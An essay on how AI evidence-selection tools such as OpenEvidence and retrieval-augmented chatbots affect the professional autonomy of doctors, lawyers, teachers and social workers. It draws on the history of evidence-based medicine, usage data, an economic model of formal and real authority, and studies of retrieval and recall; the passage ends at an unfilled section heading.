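# Professional autonomy when machines select the evidence

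## How practitioners came to rely on evidence that others select

Practitioners are professionals, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and social workers, who make decisions about individual patients, clients, pupils or cases. The public expects them to have good grounds for these decisions. The grounds often come from studies, court rulings or official guidelines, and there are far more of these than any practitioner has time to read. Since about 2024, a growing number of practitioners have handed much of the reading to AI. They type a question, and the system finds relevant documents, ranks them and produces a summary with references. A system that does this is a selection system, and what it returns is machine-selected evidence.

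This way of working raises the questions of how far practitioners' judgement is still their own and what a profession should do when a recommended action fails. Neither question is entirely new, because practitioners relied on other people to select evidence long before machines began selecting it.

### Trials, reviews and guidelines

The best evidence on whether a treatment works usually comes from a randomised trial. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so the groups should differ only in their treatment, apart from luck. A large difference in outcomes is then hard to explain by anything else.

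A single trial can still mislead. In a systematic review, reviewers fix their criteria and method in advance, then collect and assess all the studies that meet the criteria. If the results are similar enough, the reviewers may also pool the numbers in a meta-analysis. A practice guideline adds recommendations from a panel that weighs the benefits and harms of the options for a given kind of patient. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), written at the request of the US Congress, reserves the term "clinical practice guideline" for recommendations that draw on a systematic review. Until then people had used the term for almost any clinical advice, including the consensus of a few experts.

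### Evidence-based medicine

The phrase "evidence-based medicine" first appeared in print in 1991, according to *Evidence-Based Medicine*, a history of the movement, but the work behind it was older. David Sackett, a physician at McMaster University in Canada, had argued since the late 1960s that doctors should use the statistical methods of epidemiology at the bedside. In 1981, Sackett's group introduced the term "critical appraisal" for reading a study while looking for its flaws.

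A working group under Sackett and a McMaster colleague, Gordon Guyatt, set out the programme in 1992. *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence‐based medicine* quotes its central claim, that "intuition, unsystematic clinical experience, and pathophysiologic rationale" (reasoning from how a disease works in the body) are not sufficient grounds for a decision. The group believed doctors should regularly read the original studies themselves and be able to criticise their methods.

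Some doctors saw evidence-based medicine as an attack on their freedom to treat patients as they saw fit, or as cost-cutting in disguise. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence based medicine*, replied with a definition that textbooks still repeat. They defined it as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in caring for individual patients, which combines the doctor's expertise with the best external research. "Neither alone is enough", they wrote, because a doctor without expertise may apply an excellent study to a patient it does not fit, and practice goes out of date without current evidence. In their account, doctors have the final say because they use their expertise to decide whether the evidence applies to a patient at all. The founders therefore left practitioners a real role, but one that requires some knowledge of the evidence.

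Doctors did not have time to read all the research in their field. *Evidence based medicine*, an editorial by Davidoff, Haynes and colleagues (1995), counted over 6,000 articles in a single year in the 20 or so journals that matter to a specialist in adult internal medicine, or about 17 a day. Sackett and colleagues put the figure for general medicine at 19 a day and compared it with the reading time that British hospital consultants reported, which was well under an hour a week. They advised doctors to read selectively, starting from the patient in front of them. Davidoff and colleagues, Sackett among them, also offered a new journal that would select the studies worth a busy doctor's time.

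By 2000 some founders of evidence-based medicine had conceded that most doctors would never carry out every step themselves. *Practitioners of evidence based care* (Guyatt, Meade and colleagues, 2000) lists four skills: defining the problem, searching for evidence, appraising it, and weighing it against the patient's circumstances and values. After ten years of teaching these skills to trainees at McMaster, and of what they called "unsystematic observation", Guyatt and colleagues concluded that many trainees did not want to become expert and that those who did would run short of time. They proposed that most clinicians be "evidence users", who can find and apply summaries that someone else has already appraised. In a survey of British general practitioners that the paper cites, 72% already often used other people's summaries and 84% used guidelines or protocols, while 95% thought that learning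 the skills was not the best route to evidence-based medicine.

Barton (2001) wrote more bluntly in *Using clinical evidence* that the original idea that each professional should search, appraise and summarise the literature "has proved too difficult". Barton offered an alternative as editor of *Clinical Evidence*, a compendium of summaries that the National Health Service was about to send to all 33,000 principal general practitioners in England. An American foundation was already posting free copies to 400,000 US doctors.

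Guyatt and colleagues still gave two reasons for training some doctors to the full standard. Summaries do not exist for every question, and people who try to change what doctors do may want to sell a drug or save money. A doctor who can read the original studies can tell when they do. Both reasons apply just as well to machine-produced summaries.

### The people who did the selecting

The best-known selectors of evidence are the reviewers of Cochrane, a not-for-profit network that 77 people from nine countries started in Oxford in 1993. *Chapter I* of its handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024) traces the network to a complaint by the British doctor Archie Cochrane that the profession had never organised a critical summary, by specialty, of all relevant trials. Cochrane reviewers publish a protocol first, often more than two years before the review. The World Health Organization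 has since drawn on dozens of their reviews for its guidelines on breastfeeding and malaria.

Not all selection met that standard. The Institute of Medicine found thousands of guidelines in circulation, of widely varying quality and often in conflict. Panels had members with financial interests, and some panels "cherry pick" studies that suit their position even when a good systematic review exists. In one set of American bulletins on obstetrics and gynaecology, good and consistent scientific evidence supported just 29% of the recommendations. Comparing machine-selected evidence with an age in which doctors weighed the studies themselves, or impartial experts always did it for them, would therefore be a mistake. At their best, guidelines written by people stated their method and named their panel members, and every doctor who opened one saw the same text, so a critic could criticise a bad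 guideline in detail and in public.

The idea soon spread beyond medicine. The 2005 *Sicily statement on evidence-based practice* noted that many professions in health and social care had taken it up, and proposed the broader name "evidence-based practice". Researchers set up the Campbell Collaboration in 2000, on Cochrane's model, to review studies in education, social welfare and criminal justice. In 2002 the US Department of Education created the What Works Clearinghouse, which rates studies of teaching programmes. Education and social work have far fewer trials to draw on than medicine, so a teacher or social worker who asks for the evidence will more often get an answer based on little research.

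Law differs from the other professions in that lawyers work mostly from statutes and rulings, and a ruling carries weight because of the court that gave it, however good or bad the reasoning. But lawyers have relied on material that others select for at least as long. Editors of law reports choose which judgments to print, and textbook writers choose which of those to discuss.

### What a selection system adds

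Reviewers and guideline panels took over searching and appraising, two of the four skills that Guyatt and colleagues listed. They answered general questions, such as whether a drug lowers the risk of stroke, and left decisions about particular patients to the doctor. Barton stated that *Clinical Evidence* did not tell doctors what to do, and that readers still had to ask whether their patient resembled the people in the studies. Barton thought that computer systems might one day help fit evidence to individuals, but in 2001 it was unclear how they would work.

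Some tools now answer doctors' clinical questions directly. The most widely used in American medicine is OpenEvidence. *OpenEvidence*, a review for health librarians (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), describes it as a search aid that accepts questions in ordinary language, including the details of a patient's case, and returns an answer with references. The company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, prefers to call it a search engine rather than an "answer engine", but the label matters less than what the doctor reads. A doctor who gets a list of articles still has to appraise them and apply them to the patient. When the tool returns a paragraph on what to give that patient, part of both tasks has already been done.

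The system also responds in seconds. For each question, it selects afresh from reviews, trials and guidelines that people have already written; it does not carry out a systematic review. There is little evidence on how it selects them or how often it is right. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only eleven studies of the tool up to January 2026.

OpenEvidence is free for American doctors. Anyone with the federal identity number of a licensed provider can use it, and advertisements from drug and device companies pay for it. Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that on 3 December 2026 the company offered to integrate the tool into every US hospital's electronic patient records for free. Doctors at hospitals that accept can consult it from the system in which they already write their notes.

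### How many use it, and for what

The most quoted figures on the use of OpenEvidence come from the company itself. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) relayed them in May as about 65% of US doctors, or some 650,000 people, and nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April alone. Other figures from the company are lower. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) gives the company's estimate as 40% of physicians, and the systematic review cites the company for just over 40% who consult the tool daily. These figures probably count different things, such as daily users and active users.

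The medical journal JAMA published better data on the platform's use on 15 October 2026, in a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, summarizes the main results. The study covers the 30 months from January 2024 to June 2026, when 952,008 verified clinicians in the United States, including 556,200 physicians, asked the platform about 271 million questions. Monthly users, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period.

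These results are hard to reconcile with the company's 65%. If 650,000 doctors are 65% of the profession, then the 556,200 in the study are about 56%. That count covers two and a half years and includes any doctors who tried the tool once and left. The researchers may have excluded some accounts. It still seems safe to say that more than half of US doctors have used the tool, but the claim that two-thirds use it relies on the company's own figure.

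Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its articles to the platform, as the Swiss site iamedicale points out in *OpenEvidence* (2026). These ties would be a serious worry if the study had judged the quality of the platform's answers, but it only describes how the platform is used.

Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of the physicians' questions. Diagnosis, the subject of most published tests of medical AI, accounted for about 14%. Across all clinicians, 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Jena, an internist and health economist at Harvard, had put that share at about 60% in May, while still analyzing the first 90 million queries.

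Two further results bear on how well the person asking can judge the answer. Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, with the share of such questions ranging from 35% to 88% across specialties. The highest share was in emergency medicine, where it may mean little because emergency doctors routinely treat patients from every field. Among physicians, the heaviest users are those within ten years of graduation. Their share of use is about two and a half times their share of the workforce, which is one reason for the worry about lost skill.

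OpenEvidence's competitors include UpToDate, a long-established reference work that now has an AI version. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* says that millions of clinicians worldwide rely on UpToDate. It also cites Doximity's figure that 74% of US physicians use some form of AI every day. Doximity has its own AI tools for doctors.

### One typical use in each profession

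Typical use in medicine is well documented. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, told Spichak that OpenEvidence is the tool of choice for a simple lookup such as a drug dose, while a tricky case that needs a second opinion goes to a general-purpose model. The treatment questions in the JAMA study fall between these two uses. Suppose a hospital doctor describes a 78-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat, failing kidneys and a recent stomach bleed, and asks which blood thinner to give, if any. The tool returns a few paragraphs that favour one drug at a reduced dose, with references to a guideline and some trials. The usage figures cannot show whether the doctor then opens the references or just writes the prescription.

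No count on this scale seems to be public for the other three professions. Surveys of lawyers and teachers tend to ask whether they use AI at all, and a yes may mean drafting letters or making worksheets. The cases that follow therefore illustrate how such tools work and are not evidence of how common the practice is.

A lawyer acts for a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit over damage that was there when the tenant moved in. The lawyer asks a legal research tool how courts have treated missing inventories, and gets a short statement of the law with six rulings. The risk differs from the doctor's because a single contrary ruling from a higher court, if the tool has missed it, can defeat the argument even if the other six are sound.

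A teacher asks a chatbot what works for a ten-year-old pupil who reads accurately but very slowly. The chatbot recommends repeated reading aloud, three times a week, and cites two reviews. Most of the studies in those reviews may have tested younger children, or children with a different difficulty, and the teacher would have to open the reviews to find out.

A social worker must recommend a parenting programme for a mother with depression whose two children are at risk of neglect. The system summarises several trials and ranks one programme first. Its use is harder for outsiders to document in social work than in the other three professions, because the question and the answer both go into a confidential case file. The stakes are also as high as in any hospital, since the recommendation may help decide whether the children stay at home.

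## What professional autonomy is and why it is valued

The social worker with the parenting programmes signs the recommendation and may have to defend it in court. But a machine ranked the programmes, and the social worker may have read only its summary. Whether the recommendation is still the social worker's own judgement depends on what professional autonomy is, and the best-known official definition is not enough to decide the question.

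The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Seoul on Professional Autonomy and Clinical Independence* (2008) describes professional autonomy as doctors' freedom to use their judgement in treating patients "without undue or inappropriate influence by outside parties or individuals". The outsiders it mentions are mostly governments, insurers and hospital administrators, who impose rules to save money. A system that selects evidence supplies the material for doctors' judgement without imposing anything on them, and a doctor under no outside pressure may still not know whether that material is any good.

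In this report, professional autonomy means a practitioner's power to decide a case on grounds they have assessed themselves, within the standards of their profession. A practitioner can have this power without using it in every case. The requirement to stay within professional standards matches the declaration, which lists professional rules and the evidence base as limits on autonomy. A doctor who treats pneumonia with herbal tea is acting outside professional autonomy, even if they considered the choice carefully.

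### Discretion, accuracy, skill and self-government

Discretion means having more than one permitted option, while autonomy also requires a relevant basis for choosing among them. A teacher whose school allows any of five reading programmes has discretion even if she picks one for its cover.

Accuracy is how often decisions turn out right. A lawyer who copies answers from an excellent research tool may be very accurate without being autonomous, while a colleague who reads every ruling is autonomous even if they misjudge them. Whether deferring to a machine improves decisions is therefore a separate question from whether it preserves autonomy.

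Professional autonomy depends on skill, but a practitioner can have skill without autonomy. A surgeon who needs a manager's approval for every operation, for example, is still skilled but not autonomous. Someone who cannot tell a sound trial from a flawed one cannot assess the grounds for a treatment, even if they have the right to choose it. Practitioners can therefore lose autonomy by losing skill, even when no new rule or manager restricts them.

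The word "autonomy" also refers to a profession's collective right to govern itself, and much of the sociology of the professions is about this right. In *Theory and the Professions*, Freidson (1989) defined a profession as an occupation "whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do". Unlike a craft, a profession rests on theoretical knowledge that its members learn in higher education. To win this control, an occupation must persuade the state that outsiders cannot judge its work and that its members will put clients before their own gain. Freidson added that professions rarely, if ever, live up to these claims.

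A profession and its individual members can have different degrees of autonomy. Critics of Freidson's theory pointed out in the 1980s that more and more doctors worked in large organisations and took orders. According to Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, Freidson replied that the orders came from other doctors, so rank-and-file doctors had lost some freedom but the profession had not. A self-governing profession can bind all its members to one protocol or let them practise as they please. Freidson thought the second possibility was the flaw in professional self-government.

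The same dispute extended to computers. In *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization*, Haug (1988) called them the greatest threat to doctors' monopoly of medical knowledge, because knowing how to get an answer out of the machine might soon be what mattered. Freidson had replied to earlier versions of this argument that members of each profession decide what the computers store and that only they can interpret the output. Half of that reply still holds, since medical researchers write the trials and guidelines that OpenEvidence searches, but a company decides how the tool ranks and summarises them.

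### Relying on experts one cannot check

Doctors use blood tests without having checked the chemistry behind them, so "grounds they have assessed themselves" may look like an impossible standard. The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic argument that nobody should try to check everything.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person who has no evidence for a claim can rationally believe it if they have good reason to think that someone else has done the work needed to obtain that evidence. This holds even if they could not follow the evidence if they saw it. Otherwise, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a layperson who insists on working everything out alone will end up with cruder and less reliable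 beliefs.

This applies to experts too. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Practitioners are in the same position. A doctor who asks OpenEvidence about another specialty, as many do, is nearly a layperson on that question.

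Hardwig allows exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer or is acting in bad faith, and has no method for choosing sides when the best experts disagree. Suspicions about motive matter less between equals, who can test an argument whoever makes it. Doctors using a tool that drug companies pay for through advertising therefore have more reason to care who funds it if they cannot check its answers.

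A selection system is also an unusual kind of expert, because it has run no trials itself and instead selects from the work of people who have. Hardwig accepts relying on a chain of people who vouch for one another's expertise, as long as there is good reason to trust each link. For a machine, that reason would have to be a record of answers that someone has checked against the sources, and OpenEvidence's published record is short.

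If Hardwig is right, autonomy can still mean choosing where to do one's own checking. Hardwig writes, "I can and do choose where to establish my intellectual autonomy". A practitioner can examine some questions closely and have good reasons for relying on other people elsewhere. Another philosophical essay, *Why Think for Yourself*, argues that working through a question can be valuable for the inquirer's own understanding even when the attempt fails. That is easier to accept for a private inquirer than for a doctor, whose failed attempt may harm a patient.

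### Formal and real authority

Hardwig explains why it can be reasonable to defer. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) use an economic model of bosses and subordinates to explain why people who keep the right to decide may end up deciding very little. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens.

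In the model, a decider and an adviser each investigate a set of possible projects. With probability E, the decider learns which project is best and chooses it. With probability 1 − E, the decider learns nothing. The adviser is informed with probability e and, when informed, proposes a project. An uninformed decider accepts the proposal because it will probably do some good, while a blind choice could be disastrous. The adviser therefore has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases, although the decider could have rejected the proposal in any of them.

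How hard the decider works depends on the adviser. Let B be the value of the best project to the decider, and let α, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, be the fraction of B that the decider can expect from the adviser's favourite. If g(E) is the cost of becoming informed with probability E, the decider's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

A small increase in E brings in more of B, but it also replaces some cases in which the decider would have received eαB anyway. The net gain per unit of E is (1 − αe)B. The decider should stop where this equals the marginal cost:

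(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

Marginal cost rises with E. If the adviser becomes better informed (higher e) or better aligned with the decider (higher α), the left side shrinks and E has to fall to make the two sides equal again, so it makes sense for the decider to find out less for themselves.

Now let the decider be a doctor and the adviser a source of evidence. The numbers are invented. Set B at 1 and the cost of effort at E²/2, so that E = 1 − αe. Suppose an old reference work has an answer half the time, and its answer is the best one for the patient in 80% of those cases. With e = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the doctor chooses E = 0.6. A selection system then replaces it, with an answer 90% of the time that is the best one in 90% of those cases. E drops to 0.19. (An answer that is not the best counts as worth nothing, but does no harm.)

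| What happens | With the reference work | With the selection system |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor is informed and decides alone | 60% | 19% |
| The doctor accepts the best option | 16% | 66% |
| The doctor accepts a worse option | 4% | 7% |
| Neither has an answer | 20% | 8% |

Patients do better overall, since the share who get the best option rises from 76% to 85%. The adviser's real authority rises from 20% of cases to 73%, although the doctor's right to decide has not changed. Surprisingly, more bad proposals reach patients (third row), even though the new system makes slightly fewer of them than the reference work did, 9 per 100 cases against 10. This is because the doctor used to stop six of the ten and now stops fewer than two of the nine.

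The doctor in the example is choosing the best level of effort, so none of this requires laziness. Overload and urgency both make matters worse. Overload makes each case harder to look into. Aghion and Tirole show that when there is less time, the decider is more likely to approve a proposal after a cursory look, and may not look at all if the adviser is well aligned.

The model needs some adjustment for machines. A human subordinate works harder when the boss interferes less, which partly compensates the boss for the lost control, but a selection system does not prepare its answer more carefully because a particular doctor rarely checks. In the original model, α falls below 1 because the two parties want different things. With a selection system, α may also fall below 1 because the system has no record of the patient's stomach bleed, but the effect on the doctor's effort is the same. The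 example also assumes that the doctor knows e and α. Real doctors have to guess these values, and one who guesses too high will check even less than is optimal in the model.

The World Medical Association's *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) relies heavily on formal authority. It calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", a licensed doctor who must review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect care. A rule can guarantee the doctor's final authority more easily than the review, because reviewing takes effort and there is less reason to make that effort as the tools improve.

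In other professions, the practitioner may not have formal authority. For example, a court decides whether children stay with their mother, and the social worker only advises the court. If the judge usually follows the social worker, and the social worker usually follows the selection system, then the system has real authority over a decision that the law assigns to the judge. Aghion and Tirole describe similar chains in companies, where top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

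### Three hard cases

In the case of the 78-year-old patient with the irregular heartbeat, the tool offers three drug regimens, and the doctor reads the trials behind each and picks one. The list omits a procedure that closes off the small pouch of the heart where clots tend to form, which is an option for some patients who cannot safely stay on blood thinners. The doctor has assessed the grounds for preferring one drug to the other two, but not the grounds for considering only drugs, and so is autonomous only on the first question. Doctors can rely on a filter and remain autonomous, as they can when they use a textbook. A doctor who knows about the procedure and asks only about drugs has given up no autonomy, but one who assumes the list is complete has given up a good deal without noticing.

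A different doctor spends a month opening every reference behind 200 of the tool's answers about drug doses, and finds errors in two answers, both trivial. From then on the doctor follows the tool on doses without checking. Each later case is deference, because the doctor acts on the source without assessing the grounds. But the doctor can still assess them and has decided, for good reasons, not to do so for doses, which is the sort of choice Hardwig had in mind. If the 200 answers were about otherwise healthy adults, however, they don't justify relying on the tool for children or people with failing kidneys. The company may also change the tool, in which case the earlier check may no longer apply. And the doctor has to remain able to work out a dose, since a doctor who has lost that ability can no longer assess the answers and relies on the tool only out of habit.

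A doctor who rejected every tenth recommendation, whatever it contained, for fear of approving them automatically would be using discretion. But the doctor would have no grounds for the rejections, and so would not be acting autonomously. How often doctors override the system is therefore a poor measure of autonomy, though hospitals may find it tempting. A low rate may mean that a careful doctor has a good tool, or that the doctor accepts its recommendations without checking them. Aghion and Tirole identify another problem with counting overrulings in companies. Subordinates who expect a veto stop proposing things, so the count understates the boss's power.

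### Four arguments for autonomy

Defenders of autonomy often begin with local knowledge. They argue that the practitioner should decide because the right action depends on details of the case, and the practitioner who meets the client notices some that never reach the system. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) defend a strong version of the claim that some details never reach the system. They hold that people respond to features of a situation that nobody can write down as rules, and that developers would probably have coded this ability by now if anyone could. Their main examples are military, but a social worker who sees a child go quiet when a parent walks in has similar knowledge.

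The lack of an ability in current tools is poor evidence that developers will never add it. A tool that can read a patient's whole record may also find details that a doctor with ten minutes would miss. The more serious objection is that practitioners can be wrong about which cases are special, and those who see exceptions everywhere will reject good advice. The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that local knowledge is a reason for practitioners to supply the details and judge whether an answer fits the client, but not to reassess the trials.

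The argument from error gives practitioners a reason to reassess the grounds. Every selection system makes mistakes, and practitioners who check will notice some of them, which makes clients safer. Wood and Rebera give the example of a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing terrible happens. A doctor who has read only the summary, however, has nothing comparable to look at.

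The argument also leaves out false alarms, in which a practitioner rejects a correct recommendation. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100. A practitioner who catches three of the five errors but also replaces five correct recommendations with wrong ones ends up with seven errors instead of five. Autonomy helps here only if practitioners can tell good recommendations from bad ones well enough to correct more errors than they introduce, and only experiments can show whether they can.

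Answerability is a reason to value professional autonomy even when autonomy does not produce better results. A client is entitled to reasons from whoever decides the case, so that person should have assessed those reasons. Someone who has not assessed them can only repeat them and cannot answer follow-up questions. The World Medical Association holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the doctor, and it would be strange to give that responsibility to someone who could not explain the choice.

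Hardwig's argument is the obvious reply. Doctors rely on laboratory results that they could not reproduce, and patients do not feel cheated. "I use this tool because it has been right in the past" is an honest reason, and many patients would rather have better treatment than a better explanation. This seems right for measurements and perhaps for drug doses, but it is much less convincing when the choice depends on what the client cares about. A patient who fears a stroke more than another bleed needs someone who can say whether that would change the recommendation, and the tool's past record does not show this. Some laws regulate such software partly by a related test, whether a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation.

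The last argument concerns the profession as a whole. Nobody knows for certain which of several approaches is best. Practitioners who judge independently will try different things and make different mistakes, and the profession can compare the results. If everyone asks the same machine, there may be less to compare. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) warns of "oracle-style centralization of knowledge" when a single interface takes over searching, filtering, summarising and presenting. Dissent is valuable in law, for example, because courts often reconsider a settled rule only when a lawyer argues against it.

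The objection is that most variety in practice is not an experiment. Nobody assigns the treatments, few people record the reasons for them, and patients in one town just get different care from patients in the next. A randomised trial produces useful variety on purpose and with far fewer people. On this view, what professionals call autonomy is only habit.

### The dispute over "cookbook medicine"

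Doctors had this argument before, when official guidelines multiplied towards the end of the twentieth century. Critics complained of "cookbook medicine", in which the doctor follows the same recipe for every patient. Sackett and colleagues rejected the charge in 1996, arguing that a doctor needs expertise to fit evidence to a patient.

Supporters of guidelines also had a strong case. In the early 1970s, the American physician John Wennberg found that surgeons in some parts of Vermont removed tonsils many times as often as surgeons in others, and differences in illness did not seem to explain the variation. If local knowledge had guided these decisions, the rates should have followed patients' needs, but they seem to have followed surgeons' opinions.

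Appeals to local knowledge could also protect doctors from scrutiny. Haug describes a 1987 fight between eight Boston-area hospitals and a state licensing board. The state had given the board power to monitor doctors because their colleagues were reluctant to discipline them. The hospitals objected that a board of five doctors and two lawyers could not understand the particulars of a medical case. That may have been true of some cases, but hospitals could have used the same objection to resist review of any case.

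Separating autonomy from discretion resolves much of this dispute. A doctor who departs from a guideline because the patient has just had a stomach bleed is exercising autonomy, while one who departs from it because the hospital has always done things differently is only exercising discretion, which the case for professional autonomy does not cover. The World Medical Association draws a similar line when it makes the evidence base a limit on autonomy. Unjustified variation is therefore a good objection to unexamined habit, which guidelines can reduce without taking away anything worth defending.

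The critics were also right that doctors should not follow guidelines like recipes. Many guidelines were poor, as the Institute of Medicine later found, so someone had to be able to read the studies and object. Because all doctors had the same text, a doctor who departed from a recommendation could write in the notes which one and why, and colleagues could judge the reason. If many doctors departed from the same recommendation for the same reason, the panel had cause to revise it.

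Doctors find it harder to depart from machine-selected evidence in this way. The system composes a new answer each time a doctor asks a question, and a colleague with a similar patient may word the question differently and get different advice. The two doctors can then treat similar patients differently while each believes they are following the evidence, and neither has reason to explain the difference unless someone compares the answers.

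## How a machine selects evidence and what it leaves out

Most selection systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. A language model on its own can draw only on its training text, which may be out of date, and it sometimes invents references. Retrieval gives it newer material and real documents to cite.

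### From question to answer

The system starts by turning the question into a search query. Some systems search with the doctor's own words, and others have a language model rewrite them first, for example by adding a likely diagnosis. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenEvidence uses a "conductor" model to read each question and send it to the most suitable of several specialised models.

The program then searches a library of articles, guidelines and reference works, which the developer has cut into short passages. It usually represents the query and each passage as a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It ranks the passages by how close they are to the query and gives the top few to the language model. The model cites some of these passages in its answer and leaves out others. The answer usually mixes what the passages contain with what the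 model learned in training.

A study can be left out because the library does not contain it, because it ranks too low, or because the model receives it but does not use it. Similarity to the question is also a crude test of usefulness. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and the model used them in its answer.

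### What gets lost at each step

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without retrieval, and had eighteen medical experts check each of these steps. They used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and broke down expert answers into 1,924 facts that an adequate reply must contain. The medical experts then made 80,482 judgements about which passages contained those facts, which passages the models cited, and whether the models' answers were true and complete.

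The search lost the most evidence. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained any of the necessary facts, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the necessary facts. Retrieving more passages raised this share slowly and gave the models more irrelevant text.

The models then left out much of what the search had found. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. A reader who opened every passage GPT-4o cited would have found only 30.6% of the necessary facts.

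The answers were more complete than the retrieved passages because the models filled gaps from their training. GPT-4o's answers included 56.4% of the facts for which the search had found no support. These facts may well be right, but a reader can't easily tell which sentences contain them.

Overall, retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The experts judged 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers factually sound without retrieval and 62.0% with it. Llama's score for factual soundness hardly changed, but it gave only 39.4% of the facts that the search had missed, compared with 46.7% without retrieval. Models seem to stick to the passages they are given, even when those passages are the wrong ones.

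Both models date from 2024, and the retrieval method was basic. Kim and colleagues then tested two improvements. In one, the model first reasons about the question and then uses that reasoning to search. The other filters out irrelevant passages before they reach the model. With both improvements, all nine models in a wider test scored higher on exam-style questions than with basic retrieval. But the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better than with no retrieval. Basic retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's scores by 2.6 percentage points on the exam questions and 5.0 points on a set of difficult published cases, and the improvements recovered most of the loss.

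The likely reason is that strong models have already learned the established medicine that exams test and standard libraries contain, so the retrieved passages add little and the irrelevant ones distract. Retrieval can still help with a guideline from last month or a hospital's own protocol, which will not be in the training text and which these benchmarks rarely ask about. A doctor who wants to check an answer also needs references. But even with the improvements, experts in a smaller check judged 36.3% of the passages that Llama cited to be irrelevant.

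When a model rewrites a query, it can miss relevant evidence. In one case about a sick child, the model first guessed a parvovirus infection, searched for that, and never retrieved the evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis. A doctor who asks only about drugs similarly misses other kinds of treatment, but the doctor wrote the question and can reconsider it.

### Which studies a chatbot finds

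A doctor choosing a treatment also needs to know whether the system has found the relevant trials. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, tested this in July 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT running GPT-5.5, all with web search. They adapted questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews and asked for individual studies, telling the chatbots not to use reviews. They put each question to each chatbot four times in each of three roles (patient, clinician and researcher), which gave 720 answers. They compared these answers with the 442 studies the Cochrane reviewers had included.

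The average answer contained 39.2% of those studies. The share of relevant items that a system finds is called its recall. ChatGPT's recall was 63.1%, Claude's 37.0% and Gemini's 17.3%. Much of the difference came from list length, since ChatGPT named about 16 studies per answer and Gemini about four. Gemini's precision, the share of its listed studies that the reviewers had included, was slightly higher than ChatGPT's, at 69.0% against 64.6%. A doctor could not have predicted the gap in recall from the models' general ability, because all three scored about the same on a hard academic test without tools.

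Recall also varied with the user's stated role, although only the opening sentence of the question changed. It was 42.8% for researchers, 38.6% for clinicians and 36.1% for patients. These differences are small, but a clinician cannot see that a researcher would have received a longer list. Repeating a question also changed the list. When Gemini answered the same question twice, the two answers shared on average only 56% of the included studies that either cited, compared with 80% for ChatGPT. Across all 720 answers, the chatbots found 74.2% of the studies at least once and never found the remaining 114.

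With each doubling of a study's sample size, the odds that at least one answer cited it rose by 50%, so a trial with 800 patients would have more than three times the odds of an otherwise similar trial with 100. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for sample size, neither publication year nor free access made a clear difference, and the effect of citations in other papers fell just short of statistical significance.

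A preference for large trials can be reasonable, because they give more precise estimates and reviewers usually give them more weight when pooling results. An answer that misses 60% of the studies may therefore miss much less than 60% of the information. But small trials may be the only ones on patients like the one a doctor is treating. If chatbots have the same preference outside medicine, it will matter more to teachers and social workers, who have few large trials to draw on.

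A recall of 39% is hard to judge. Earlier chatbots mostly did worse on other topics. In one of the studies that Liu and colleagues cite, ChatGPT found one of 24 trials and Microsoft's Bing found two. Cochrane reviewers set a very high standard, since they search systematically and may spend years on a review. Without a chatbot, a doctor would realistically spend a few minutes alone with a search engine and would probably find fewer studies than ChatGPT did, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. They also left out the chatbots' "deep research" modes, which search for longer and might find more.

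Telling the chatbots to avoid reviews also made the test artificial. In ordinary use, a chatbot could find the Cochrane review, in which experts have already collected the trials. Low recall of individual studies then matters less, provided that a good, recent review exists and the system ranks it highly.

### When studies disagree

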